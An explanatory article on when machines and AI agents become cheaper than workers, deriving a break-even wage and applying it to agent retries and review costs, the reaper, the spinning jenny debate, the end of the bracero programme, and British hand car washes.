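# When AI is cheaper than a worker: cost thresholds for automation in fast food, software and other work

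## How to calculate when a machine is cheaper than a worker

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or computer programs. Whether an employer automates a task depends on whether a machine can do it and whether the machine costs less than the people it would replace. A machine can be capable of a task decades before it is cheaper than people. People may remain cheaper where pay is low or where a firm has too little work to keep a machine busy. The basic comparison is the same for a harvesting machine, a robot at a fryer and an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor.

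Inventors made the main technical breakthroughs in the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, in the early 1830s, but farmers in the American Midwest began to buy reapers in large numbers only in the mid-1850s. Guinnane and Wright (2023) recount the economic historian Paul David's 1966 explanation in their memoir of him, *Paul A. David*. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, so it made sense only for a farmer who planted enough grain to justify the price. Over those twenty years, it became worth buying on more farms because reapers became cheaper, farms grew as settlers cleared land, and harvest wages rose during the boom of the Crimean War.

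*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) applies a similar calculation to AI. The employer divides the system's development cost by its number of uses, then adds the cost of each use and an allowance for the risk of errors. The paper argues that an AI system that can do a task may therefore still cost more than a worker.

### What goes into the comparison

The human side of the comparison is the full labour cost of an hour of work, which is the wage plus payroll taxes, benefits, hiring and training. Private employers in the US paid an average of $46.89 an hour in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). In leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, a full-time worker cost $27.95 an hour and a part-time worker $17.21. These figures exclude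 hiring and training.

A machine has a fixed cost and a running cost. The fixed cost is what the firm pays to buy, build or install the system, regardless of how much the firm uses it. The running cost is what each additional unit of work costs once the system is in place, including energy, materials and computing. Suppliers of language models usually charge for computing by the token, a small unit of text.

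The cost of using a machine also includes paying people for review time, which is the time they spend checking the system's work, correcting it or taking over from it. Many systems do only some of a task's steps and leave the rest to people, which is called partial automation. The cost of making a system accurate enough often determines how many steps are worth automating.

### The break-even wage

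Suppose a firm has Q units of work to do each year and a person needs h hours for each. At a full labour cost of w dollars an hour, doing the work by hand costs whQ a year. With the machine, the firm pays for these things instead:

- aK, a year's share of the purchase price K, where the factor a spreads the price over the machine's life with interest;
- M, yearly upkeep;
- cQ, the running cost c of each accepted result, multiplied by the yearly volume;
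- wvhQ, the labour cost of review, where v is the share of the original human hours that review still takes up.

The machine is cheaper when aK + M + cQ + wvhQ is less than whQ. Moving the review term to the other side and dividing by the hours gives the break-even wage, the hourly labour cost above which the machine is cheaper than the worker:

w* = (aK + M + cQ) / ((1 − v)hQ)

The numerator is what the firm spends on the machine in a year, and the denominator is the number of human hours the machine saves in that year. The factor a comes from the formula banks use for the yearly payment on a loan, a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the interest rate and n is the machine's life in years. At 10% interest over five years, a is about 0.264, compared with 0.2 without interest.

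Higher volume lowers the break-even wage by spreading the fixed cost and upkeep over more tasks, but the running cost per task stays the same, so w* can never fall below c / ((1 − v)h). A higher wage also makes review more expensive, so if checking takes as long as doing the job (v = 1), no wage is high enough to justify the machine. David's threshold for the reaper comes from solving the same equation for acreage, with the wage known.

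### A machine with a purchase price

A hypothetical machine costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year, including energy and materials. At the firm's interest rate of 10%, the purchase price works out to $26,380 a year, which brings the total to $36,380 a year. The machine saves 2,000 hours of work a year, about one full-time job, so the break-even wage is $36,380 divided by 2,000, or about $18 an hour.

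By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages, such a machine would be cheaper than a full-time restaurant or hotel worker but slightly more expensive than a part-time one. In a business with half as much work, the same machine would save 1,000 hours. Its yearly cost would stay the same, so the break-even wage would double to about $36, well above what either worker costs. Low demand, like low pay, can therefore make it cheaper to keep workers than to buy the machine.

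Firms can get round this by sharing a machine. Two businesses that each have 1,000 hours of suitable work could buy one between them and bring the figure back to $18, provided they do not both need it at the same time. Nineteenth-century farmers did something similar. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farms among the early buyers of reapers, along with local markets and cooperative exchanges through which farmers bought and sold reaping services. This is a serious objection to David's account, because it means that a single farm's acreage was often the wrong Q to use. Guinnane and Wright accept much of the criticism but point out that larger farms in the 1860 census still used implements more intensively.

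Wages may also have mattered less than the original account suggests. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, applied an extended version of David's model to the years 1850 to 1870 and found that better reaper design explained most of the spread, followed by larger operations and then by changes in the prices of labour and machines. A better design can save more hours, need less upkeep or last longer, and any of these lowers the break-even wage in the formula even if pay doesn't change.

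### An agent that fails half the time

A rented AI agent can have almost no fixed cost, so the calculation depends mainly on how often it fails and how long its work takes to review. Suppose a task takes a person two hours. An agent costs $10 per attempt, half its attempts are usable, and a person spends half an hour reviewing every attempt. On average, the firm needs two attempts to get one usable result, which takes $20 of computing and one hour of review. The agent therefore saves one hour of work, and the break-even wage is $20 divided by one hour, or $20 an hour.

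The relevant figure is the cost per accepted result, which is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of results good enough to use. At a labour cost of $20 an hour, this comes to $40, the same as the person would have cost, so the $10 listed price of an attempt is a poor guide. Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agent set-ups on one software task and found that the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median completed run.

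A 50% success rate means an average of two attempts per task only if every task has the same chance of success. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) works out what happens when the chances differ. If half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, one attempt still completes half of them. But nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so a second attempt on the failures succeeds only 18% of the time.

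In the example above, a second attempt costs $10 and takes half an hour to review. On average, it saves a person about 22 minutes of work (18% of two hours). The review alone takes longer than that, so the second attempt loses money at any wage. The firm does best to try once and hand failures to a person, which keeps the break-even wage at $20. Always allowing a second attempt would raise it to about $35.

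Huang checked the effect against recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software repairs. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average computing cost per completed task from about $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional completion from the fourth attempt cost about $10. These sums are small beside an engineer's pay, so further attempts may still be worthwhile when an automatic test checks them, but the case is much weaker when a person has to read every attempt. Agents that learn from a failed attempt before trying again might do better, but Huang's calculation leaves them out.

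### How much review is enough

The formula treats v as a fixed number, but people choose how carefully to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice as a search: the longer the reviewer looks, the less likely they are to have missed an error. In the paper's main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and causes a loss of ten hours if missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of the system's drafts contain an error.

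Above that level, review time falls more slowly than the error rate. On the same figures, a reviewer should spend about 20 minutes on a draft from a system that is wrong half the time, and about 9 minutes if it is wrong one time in twenty. The error rate falls tenfold, but review time falls by only a little more than half. The exact numbers depend on the assumed shape of the search, as Lijo shows, but it would be rash to assume that v falls in proportion to a system's error rate.

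Skipping the review makes v look small, but the errors then turn up later, often for someone else to fix. The formula leaves them out because it assumes that the machine's accepted work is as good as the worker's. To account for them, Lijo adds a second break-even figure, the cost per error at which the saving disappears. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

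Reviewers who trust a machine too much can miss many of its errors. Lijo had one AI model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the experiment is only suggestive about people in offices and kitchens.

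### Saved minutes and whole shifts

The break-even wage calculation assumes that the employer stops paying for every hour the machine saves, but staff schedules seldom allow this. Suppose the 2,000 hours in the machine example come from a restaurant that opens every day, so the machine saves about five and a half hours a day. If those hours fall in one block, the manager can drop a shift. If they are spread across three workers, each freed for a little under two hours in gaps of a few minutes, the restaurant may still need all three at lunchtime, and its payroll would not change.

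The denominator should include only the hours that the employer stops paying for or puts to another use of equal value. If rescheduling recovers only half of the 2,000 hours, the break-even wage is $36 again, even if the machine works as promised. Spare minutes have some value when staff use them to serve more customers or to clean, but that value is easy to overestimate.

A system can be cheaper than labour and in daily use without any visible loss of jobs. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that growing output and reassigned staff can offset the time an employer saves on particular tasks, and that the saving may appear as slower hiring or shorter hours as well as dismissals.

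### When it pays to wait

A machine that is cheaper than a worker can still be a bad purchase today if its price is falling. If labour costs $25 an hour, the $100,000 machine from the earlier example replaces $50,000 of labour a year at a cost of $36,380, a gain of about $13,600. If the firm expects the machine's price to drop by 30% within a year, it should keep its workers for another year, because waiting loses the $13,600 gain but saves $30,000 on the purchase.

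By this calculation, labour would have to cost about $33 an hour before buying at once made sense. A more exact calculation lowers the figure to about $31, because a machine bought now wears out a year sooner and the firm can then replace it at the lower price a year sooner. Either way, if labour costs between $18 and a little over $30 an hour, the expected fall in price makes the firm better off waiting. This depends on a forecast, and if the price cut never comes, a firm that waited has lost the gain from buying earlier.

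Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, carries this reasoning over to AI systems that improve as well as get cheaper. A firm in Tewari's model can deploy a system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deployment has a set-up cost that the firm cannot recover, and the installed system captures only a share of later progress. If progress speeds up, waiting gains in proportion to the chance that adoption will pay later, while immediate deployment gains in proportion to the share captured. When that share is the smaller of the two, better prospects for AI strengthen the case for holding off. (Tewari also allows for what the firm learns by using the system, which favours an early start.)

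In one illustrative case, the technology is expected to be 80% better at the next date. If the installed system captures a fifth of that improvement, immediate deployment has a value of −0.098, compared with 0.117 for a pilot and 0.014 for waiting. If it captures four fifths, immediate deployment has a value of 0.358, more than either alternative. The units are arbitrary and Tewari chose the inputs to show the pattern, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real firms should wait. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI companies.

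The problem mostly doesn't apply to rented software. A firm that pays by the task will pay next year's price next year, whether or not it starts now. In the agent example, a firm whose labour costs $25 an hour gains $5 on every task from the first day, and it loses nothing by having started early when the price drops. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall in token prices, for a given level of performance, at between tenfold and a thousandfold. A firm that had to buy that capability outright would have strong reason to wait, but one that rents has little reason beyond the cost of connecting the software to its own systems and training people to use it, which it may have to pay again if it switches.

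### The same rule across many tasks

Most firms have many tasks, some much easier for AI than others, so the useful question is often how many of them to hand over at the going wage. Esposito and Zhang, whose paper dates from November 2026, answer it with the same inequality. Each task in their model takes a person one hour. The AI method needs k/γ units of computing at a price p, and v hours of human review and correction. The requirement k varies from task to task and already includes retries, while γ measures how efficient the AI is. A firm gives a task to AI when pk/γ + wv is no more than w, which puts the cutoff at

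k* = γ(1 − v)w / p

Tasks that need less computing than k* go to AI and the rest stay with people. The break-even wage comes from setting the fixed cost and upkeep to zero and h to one hour, writing c for pk/γ, and solving for w. Higher pay and better AI raise the cutoff, and more expensive computing lowers it. A wage rise therefore moves only the tasks near the cutoff. The rule applies to workflows where the system is already installed. According to Esposito and Zhang, if integration has a fixed cost, the discounted savings must cover that as well.

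In the model's starting values, computing requirements are spread evenly from 0 to 2 units, review takes 20% of the human time, and AI does 20% of tasks, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. If AI becomes 50% more efficient, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and AI takes 30% of tasks. A 50% rise in wages would have the same effect.

AI's share of tasks reaches 30% only if the price of computing stays fixed. In the model the price rises, because firms would want 50% more computing at the old price and suppliers provide more only at a higher price. Esposito and Zhang's central assumption is that supply grows by 1% for each 1% rise in price. With wages and output held fixed, the price then rises by about 14% and AI does 26% of tasks. If supply responds only a quarter as strongly, the price rises by about 20% and AI's share is 25%. In the full model, where wages and output also change, the same efficiency gain,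 together with cheaper business start-ups, raises consumption after 15 years by 8.0% when computing is easy to expand and by 5.7% when it is scarce. Esposito and Zhang do not offer these scenarios as forecasts.

Demand for AI can raise the cost of using it. In the spring of 2026, *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis reported a 40% rise in the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, as demand for language models and coding agents jumped. The cost of any given level of performance can still fall steeply when rental prices rise, since newer models may get more out of each chip. But a firm that kept the same agent, and whose supplier raised its price by the same 40%, would pay $14 an attempt instead of $10. Its break-even wage would rise from $20 to $28 an hour, so a worker at $25 an hour would be cheaper again.

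## The spinning jenny in Britain, France and India

The spinning jenny was a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads of cotton at once. James Hargreaves, a handloom weaver in Lancashire in northern England, developed it in the mid-1760s. A spinning wheel turned a single spindle, the rod that twists the fibre and collects the yarn, while the spinner drew out the cotton with her fingers. In the jenny, one wheel turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out the cotton. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard for home use.

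Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories that received state aid, although the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. No record shows anyone in India considering the machine, though Bengal alone spun far more cotton than Britain and France together. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2007) argued that the price of the machine relative to spinners' wages explained these differences.

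A spinning wheel cost about a shilling, or 12 pence. A 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings. An English woman who spun for a full day earned 6.25 pence in the late 1780s, so a jenny cost her about 134 days' pay. In France, a jenny cost 2,800 sous and a full day's spinning paid 9 sous, so it cost 311 days' pay.

### Allen's calculation

Allen worked out the return to a woman who bought a jenny to use in her own home, with these inputs:

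- **Price:** 840 pence in England and 2,800 sous in France.
- **Upkeep:** a tenth of the price each year.
- **Life:** ten years.
- **Working time:** the equivalent of 100 full days of spinning a year, or 40% of a 250-day working year.
- **Speed:** three times as much yarn per hour as with a wheel.

Several of these are educated guesses. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies, and he halved them. The upkeep figure comes from the Ambar Charkha, a four-spindle hand machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. The 40% figure has better support from the period. In 1797 the English writer Sir Frederick Eden estimated that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound a day, but one with a family only two and a half pounds a week.

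At three times the speed, the spinner makes her usual amount of yarn in 33⅓ days instead of 100, which saves 66⅔ days. In England those days are worth 417 pence. Upkeep takes 84 pence, leaving a gain of 333 pence a year. The rate of return is the interest rate r at which ten such yearly gains are worth exactly the purchase price:

840 = 333/(1 + r) + 333/(1 + r)² + … + 333/(1 + r)¹⁰

In Britain, the return on a jenny was 38%. In France, the days of work it saved were worth 600 sous a year and upkeep took 280, leaving a gain of 320 sous. The machine cost 2,800 sous, so the return was 2.5%. Other investments paid about 15%, so an English spinner had good reason to buy a jenny and a French one did not. In India the return was −5.2%, so the savings never repaid the price. Allen warns that the Indian figure is conjecture. He had no Indian jenny prices, so he estimated one from the general cost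 of capital goods, and he assumed that women earned half as much as male labourers.

With the same inputs and interest at 15%, the formula from the previous section gives a break-even wage of 3.8 pence a day in England, below the 6.25 pence that spinners earned. In France the break-even wage was 12.6 sous, above the 9 sous that spinners earned.

Allen also varied the two least certain inputs, assuming that the jenny doubled or quadrupled a spinner's speed and that the spinner worked between 30% and 50% of full time. The English return then ranged from 12% to 59%. The French return reached 15% in only one of the nine combinations and was far below the English return in all of them.

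### How many days a year the jenny ran

The calculation assumes that a spinner who buys a machine that triples her daily output still makes the same amount of yarn, leaving the machine idle for 332 days a year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found this implausible, not least because Allen himself wrote that women bought jennies to increase their earnings. The assumption also limits what the machine can be worth, since even an infinitely fast jenny could save a French spinner no more than her 100 days of work a year, a return of about 18%.

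Gragnolati and colleagues kept Allen's inputs but assumed the spinner would keep working 100 days a year and sell three times as much yarn. The return rose to 139% in England and 53.5% in France, so the jenny was worth buying in both countries.

They valued the additional yarn at what it cost to spin by hand, and called this a safe assumption because a lower price would have driven spinners using wheels out of business. But jennies did drive them out, and by 1780 larger workshop jennies were already threatening the earnings of women who had 24-spindle machines at home. An early buyer might have earned a 139% return for a year or two, but hardly for ten.

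The two calculations differ only in how many days the jenny runs. Each day at the jenny produces as much yarn as three days at the wheel, a gain of two days' pay. Dividing the yearly upkeep plus a 15% return on the price by this gain gives the number of days the jenny must run each year to cover both.

| | England | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny, in days of a spinner's pay | 134 | 311 | about 380 |
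| Days of use a year needed for a 15% return | 20 | 47 | about 57 |
| Return at 33 days of use (Allen) | 38% | 2.5% | −5.2% |
| Return at 100 days of use (Gragnolati and colleagues) | 139% | 53.5% | about 41% |

Gragnolati and colleagues did not cover India. The other Indian figures in the table follow from Allen's −5.2% and are just as conjectural.

Allen's figure of 33 days of use happens to fall between the break-even points for England and France, so his calculation shows the jenny as profitable in England but not in France. It would be profitable everywhere at 100 days and nowhere at 15. Low wages more than doubled the use needed to break even in France, but a French spinner who used the jenny enough would still have gained by buying one. The result therefore depends on how many hours a year the machine is used as well as on the wage.

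Allen first defended the short working year, suggesting in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that spinners worked only as long as they needed to reach a certain level of consumption. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), he accepted that constant hours were more realistic, but maintained that the jenny was still profitable only in England once the calculation included the other steps in making yarn. Workers had to clean and card the cotton (comb it into a loose strand) before spinning, and wind the yarn into hanks afterwards. The jenny did not speed up these steps, which Allen estimated took 1.07 days per pound of yarn, slightly longer than the spinning itself.

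A rough calculation with these figures supports his claim. A woman who worked 100 days a year and did every step herself would spend about 76 days preparing cotton and winding yarn, and only 24 running the jenny. That was enough to earn a return of about 22% in England, but in France she would never have recovered the jenny's price.

The French result now depends on the woman working alone. Two French women who each worked 100 days a year and shared a jenny would have run it for about 47 days, just enough for a 15% return. American farmers shared reapers in much the same way. But much of the cotton French spinners used came from the eastern Mediterranean and had short fibres. It needed more careful preparation before a jenny could spin it without breakages, which would have left fewer days to run the machine. On the available evidence, a small change in a French household's circumstances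 could have determined whether a jenny was worth buying.

### How much English spinners earned

The English wage is also disputed. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider collected records of what hand spinners produced and earned, and concluded that spinning was poorly paid. Allen had put a full day's pay in the mid-eighteenth century at 8 pence, based on a handful of estimates by contemporary writers. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider enlarged their collection to 4,283 daily wages, and the vast majority of those from around 1750 are below 8 pence. After adjusting for date, fibre and type of worker, wages in account books, which record actual payments, are about 37% lower than those reported by outside commentators.

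Allen agreed in 2018 that spinners earned little, but attributed this to short hours. A woman who worked 40% of full time at 8 pence a day would earn 3.2 pence, close to the earnings recorded after 1730. He also objected that much of the evidence on output came from spinning schools and charities, whose workers were either still learning or too poor to support themselves.

Allen assumed that an ordinary woman could spin a pound of coarse cotton a day. He checked this against Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade, which gives the cost of spinning a pound in 1760 as 9 pence. Female servants earned the equivalent of about 8.3 pence a day, so a pound must have taken about 1.09 days, which is close to Allen's assumption.

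Humphries and Schneider replied that women this poor had little reason to turn work down. Many spun full time when merchants supplied fibre and did other work, or none, when they didn't, so a low recorded wage was often the pay for a full day. They also read Guest differently. Guest describes a weaver who used 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days and needed three adults to supply him. If half of their labour went into preparation, a full day of spinning produced only 0.57 pounds of yarn. Thomas Jefferson recorded that enslaved women on his estate in Virginia spun half a pound of cotton a day, apparently working through all the hours of daylight.

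If 3.2 pence was the pay for a full day, an English jenny cost about 262 days' pay instead of 134 and had to be used 39 days a year instead of 20 to be worth buying. England's figures would then be much closer to France's, and a woman who prepared her own cotton and ran the jenny for 24 days a year would have been better off keeping her wheel.

The French wage could be wrong in the same way. Both countries' figures come from one English traveller, Arthur Young, and Humphries and Schneider point out that a proper comparison would need records of what French spinners were paid. If Young overstated pay in both countries, as he may have, the gap between them could still be real. Allen's ranking of the two countries is therefore more reliable than his conclusion about either one.

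### Whether high wages explain the invention

Karl Marx stated the basic rule in the machinery chapter of *Capital* (1867), which is chapter 15 in English editions. An employer compares the cost of a machine with the wages it replaces, so employers don't use machines where labour is very cheap. Marx's claim is about who uses a machine that already exists.

Allen also applies the rule to invention. Developing a machine takes time and money, and people have little reason to spend either where the finished machine would lose money. The jenny was therefore worth developing only in England. Hargreaves spent about three years on it with the support of Robert Peel, a small farmer and textile merchant, and Allen puts the total cost at no more than £500. Allen thinks the idea was simple and the hard part was getting the spindles, clamps and bar to work together.

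Even on this account, high wages were not enough. The Dutch were also well paid, but the Netherlands had no cotton industry, so an inventor there would have had no one to sell a jenny to. The number of likely users affects the reward for inventing a machine, much as hours of use affect the reward for buying one.

To explain the timing, *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013) estimates the rate of return a jenny would have earned in England at earlier dates. The return was below 3% until 1700, when it jumped to 20%, and it reached about 33% by the middle of the 18th century. It rose because women's wages rose, as the wool and linen trades needed more and more spinners.

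This could explain why nobody introduced such a machine in the seventeenth century. It does less to explain why the jenny appeared in the 1760s, because by these figures one had been worth buying for more than sixty years before Hargreaves built it. Allen's wage series once peaked at 12 pence a day around 1770, close to the date of the invention, but he has since dropped that figure. Humphries and Schneider note that without it his series shows no change in pay between 1750 and 1779.

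Humphries and Schneider also question whether a daily wage is the right measure. Merchants paid spinners by the pound, so a merchant who wanted cheaper yarn would have looked at the rate per pound, not how long each pound took to spin. In 2,187 observations of these rates, they find no significant trend over time and no jump around 1760, after allowing for the fibre, the worker and the type of source.

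Humphries and Schneider argue almost the reverse of Allen's explanation, that the jenny's purpose was to make cheap, unskilled workers more productive. The early jenny was so low and awkward that adults found it uncomfortable, while a contemporary described children of nine to twelve working it with ease. Allen objects that women did the spinning before the jenny and operated it afterwards, so the less they earned, the less the machine could save.

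That objection assumes that the operator is paid as much as the spinner she replaces. If a child on half pay could run the jenny, each day of use would save two and a half days of a woman's pay instead of two, and a French jenny would need about 37 days of use a year instead of 47. Cheap child labour could therefore have encouraged the use of jennies even though cheap adult labour discouraged it.

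Gragnolati and colleagues conclude that demand for a machine may be necessary for its invention but is not enough, since by their figures the jenny would have been profitable in France and no French inventor produced it. Allen's argument about adoption has held up better than his argument about invention. Nobody in the dispute has shown that a jenny was as good a purchase in France as in England, and the difference in wages is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the difference in how many jennies the two countries had. But it does not explain why a weaver in Lancashire built the machine in the 1760s, when by Allen's estimate it would already have been profitable in 1700.

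## When labour becomes dearer or cheaper: American farms and British car washes

England and France differed in much besides spinners' pay, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wages on the use of machines. A sudden change in the number of workers within one country comes closer. American farms lost a large part of their seasonal workforce at the end of 1964. In Britain, a growing supply of cheap labour from the mid-2000s allowed hand car washes to replace machines that were already in use.

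From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the US and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. At the programme's height, almost half a million came each year. To raise pay and employment for American farm workers, the US government increased the wage that farmers had to offer braceros in March 1962, then ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The number of braceros had already fallen to about 180,000 in the final year.

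### Farm wages after the braceros left

Farm wages rose in 1965, and the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, took this as evidence that the policy had worked. But wages also rose in states that had never employed braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, therefore compared states by how much they had depended on the programme. They used government archives to work out braceros' share of each state's seasonal farm labour in 1955. The share was above 20% in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, and averaged about a third across the six. Another 17 states had a few braceros, and 23 had none.

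Between 1964 and 1969, average farm wages rose by roughly 14% in both groups of states that had employed braceros and by about 21% in the states that had not, according to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The formal test uses each state's exact share instead of three groups:

wage = state effect + period effect + γ × (bracero share in 1955, counted only after 1964)

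The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for nationwide changes. A positive γ would mean that wages rose more where farms had lost more workers. The estimates are negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They are precise enough to rule out large gains. If farmers could not change their equipment, methods or crops, standard theory implies that wages would rise by about 13% in a state that lost a third of its seasonal workers. If farmers could add equipment but not adopt new methods or crops, the rise would be about 3%. Both figures are too high to fit the data. Few Americans took the braceros' jobs, and because Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose, unauthorised workers probably did not fill the gap either.

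The agricultural economist Philip Martin, writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which favours lower immigration, says farm wages began to move higher in 1965. In 1966 the United Farm Workers union won table-grape pickers a 40% raise, from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. Average pay in California could still have risen no faster than elsewhere, since this was only one union's success. But a comparison between states would miss a rise that spread to all of them, for instance if farmers everywhere had previously kept pay down by threatening to bring in braceros. Clemens and colleagues think this unlikely. The threat should have been more credible in states with a few braceros than in states with none, yet their result is much the same whichever group they use for comparison.

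### Crops with and without a machine

Harvesting tomatoes employed more braceros than any other job. Scientists at the University of California, Davis, had spent the 1950s developing a mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it. The machine cut the plants at ground level and shook off the fruit, while twelve people on board removed green tomatoes and clods of earth. According to Huffman (2012), *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, the harvest took 5.3 hours of labour per ton by hand and 2.9 hours with the early machine.

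Sorting, a form of review time, took more than half as many hours as hand picking had. Electronic sorters arrived in the mid-1970s and, with other improvements, eventually cut the total to 0.4 hours per ton. The machine then saved 4.9 hours per ton instead of 2.4, which would halve its break-even wage if it cost the same per ton to own and run.

In 1961, 25 mechanical harvesters picked about 0.5% of California's processing tomatoes, which are used for ketchup and sauces. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), The Henry Ford museum's history of the machine, puts the share at 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970. Between 1965 and 1966, the number of harvesters roughly doubled, from 250 to 512, while their share of the crop more than tripled. Each machine apparently picked far more than before, which spread its cost over more tomatoes.

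Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio, which had hardly any braceros to lose and saw no such jump. The comparison is imperfect because, according to California's agriculture department (CDFA), Midwestern growers mostly raised tomatoes in small fields on family farms. A harvester would have been harder to justify there even after the same loss of labour. Size still mattered decades later, when, according to Huffman, harvesting cost about $28 a ton with the large machines used in California and $48 with the smaller ones used in the Midwest and East. In California, the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82% by 1971.

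The effect on other crops depended largely on whether a machine was available. The last column of the table compares output in states that had relied on braceros with output in states that had not.

| Crop | Mechanisation when the programme ended | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Processing tomatoes | Harvester on sale but little used | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | Machines picked 78% of the crop | Small, brief fall |
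| Sugar beets | About 40% of farms thinned and weeded by machine | Larger, longer fall |
| Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall |

Mechanisation of cotton and sugar beets also sped up where braceros had been common, although the sugar-beet figures cover only one year after the programme ended. Growers of the crops in the last row could not solve the shortage by buying machines. Strawberries ripen unevenly and shoppers reject bruised ones, so growers still picked fresh strawberries by hand in 2012, at a cost of about $615 a ton in California.

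Clemens and colleagues use these adjustments to explain why wages did not respond. In their model, some farms use a machine while others still work by hand. If pay rose above the break-even wage, more farms would buy machines and hire fewer people until pay fell back. A loss of workers therefore leads to more machines instead of higher wages. Where no machine is available, pay can rise further, but only until growing something else becomes more profitable. The model treats farms as alike, but real farms differ in size and therefore in their break-even wage, so pay should have risen at least a little as smaller farms mechanised.

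The wage figures may also understate what labour cost. Even if the hourly wage stays the same, labour costs a grower more when pickers take longer to find or ripe fruit risks being left in the field. Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture wrote in 1967 that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit a replacement workforce. For a perishable crop, that shortage alone could have made a harvester worth buying.

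### New inventions after 1964

The tomato harvester was already on sale when the braceros left, so its rapid spread is evidence about adoption rather than invention. Allen's thesis is weaker on invention. To look for new inventions, San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of US harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 and matched 2,563 of them to 16 crops. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2% in tobacco to 55% in lettuce.

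Each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign labour raised its patents by 3.3% after the programme ended. A crop with a share 16 points higher (one standard deviation) gained about 71%, or nearly three patents a year on top of an average of four. The increase began almost at once and lasted at least 15 years. San takes the quick start as a sign that some of the inventions were nearly ready. The increase was strongest for harvesting, which took about half of all labour on these crops. Patents for working the soil, which took much less labour, showed no clear increase.

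A patent does not guarantee a machine that farmers can use. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers, yet nearly fifty years later people still cut iceberg lettuce by hand. Invention also did not make up for what farm owners had lost. In the states that had employed braceros, land values in the counties that had depended on them most fell relative to other counties, and the gap remained in 1982.

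### Where the British car-wash figures come from

According to a widely repeated statistic, the number of automatic roller car washes in Britain fell by 50% between 2003 and 2018, while the number of hand car washes rose by 50%. The economics commentator Duncan Weldon gave these figures in an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated them in *People are Taking the Robots' Jobs*. The quotation includes no source for them.

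The closest match is a claim by the Petrol Retailers Association, which represents petrol-station owners, that the number of mechanical washes on forecourts fell from 9,000 in 2000 to 4,200 about 15 years later. Green Flag, a vehicle-breakdown company, reports the claim in its article *Automatic car washes dying out as the hand car wash cleans up*. The fall is about the same size as the one Weldon gives, but over different years.

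Weldon's figure of a 50% increase in hand washes is harder to reconcile with other accounts. Clark and Colling, in *Work in Britain's Informal Economy*, write that the UK had virtually no roadside hand washes in 2004. They cite a Car Wash Association estimate of more than 10,000 by 2013, compared with 7,000 mechanised sites, a category that includes high-powered jet washes.

These counts come from trade bodies for the businesses that were losing customers, and Clark and Colling suspect that the number of hand washes is too high. They mapped hand washes in Leicester and Nottingham between 2014 and 2016 and found 46 permanent ones. The two cities have about 1% of the UK's population, so the same number per person would give roughly 4,600 nationwide. Even that would be a large industry to have appeared in about a decade.

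The Car Wash Association links the growth of hand car washes to immigration from eastern Europe in the mid-2000s, but sites also became easier to find. Supermarkets had taken much of the petrol trade from roadside stations, and 6,000 pubs closed between 2007 and 2012. Clark argues in *Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* that these empty forecourts and car parks made the new businesses possible. A hand wash needs little besides a site, so its fixed cost is low.

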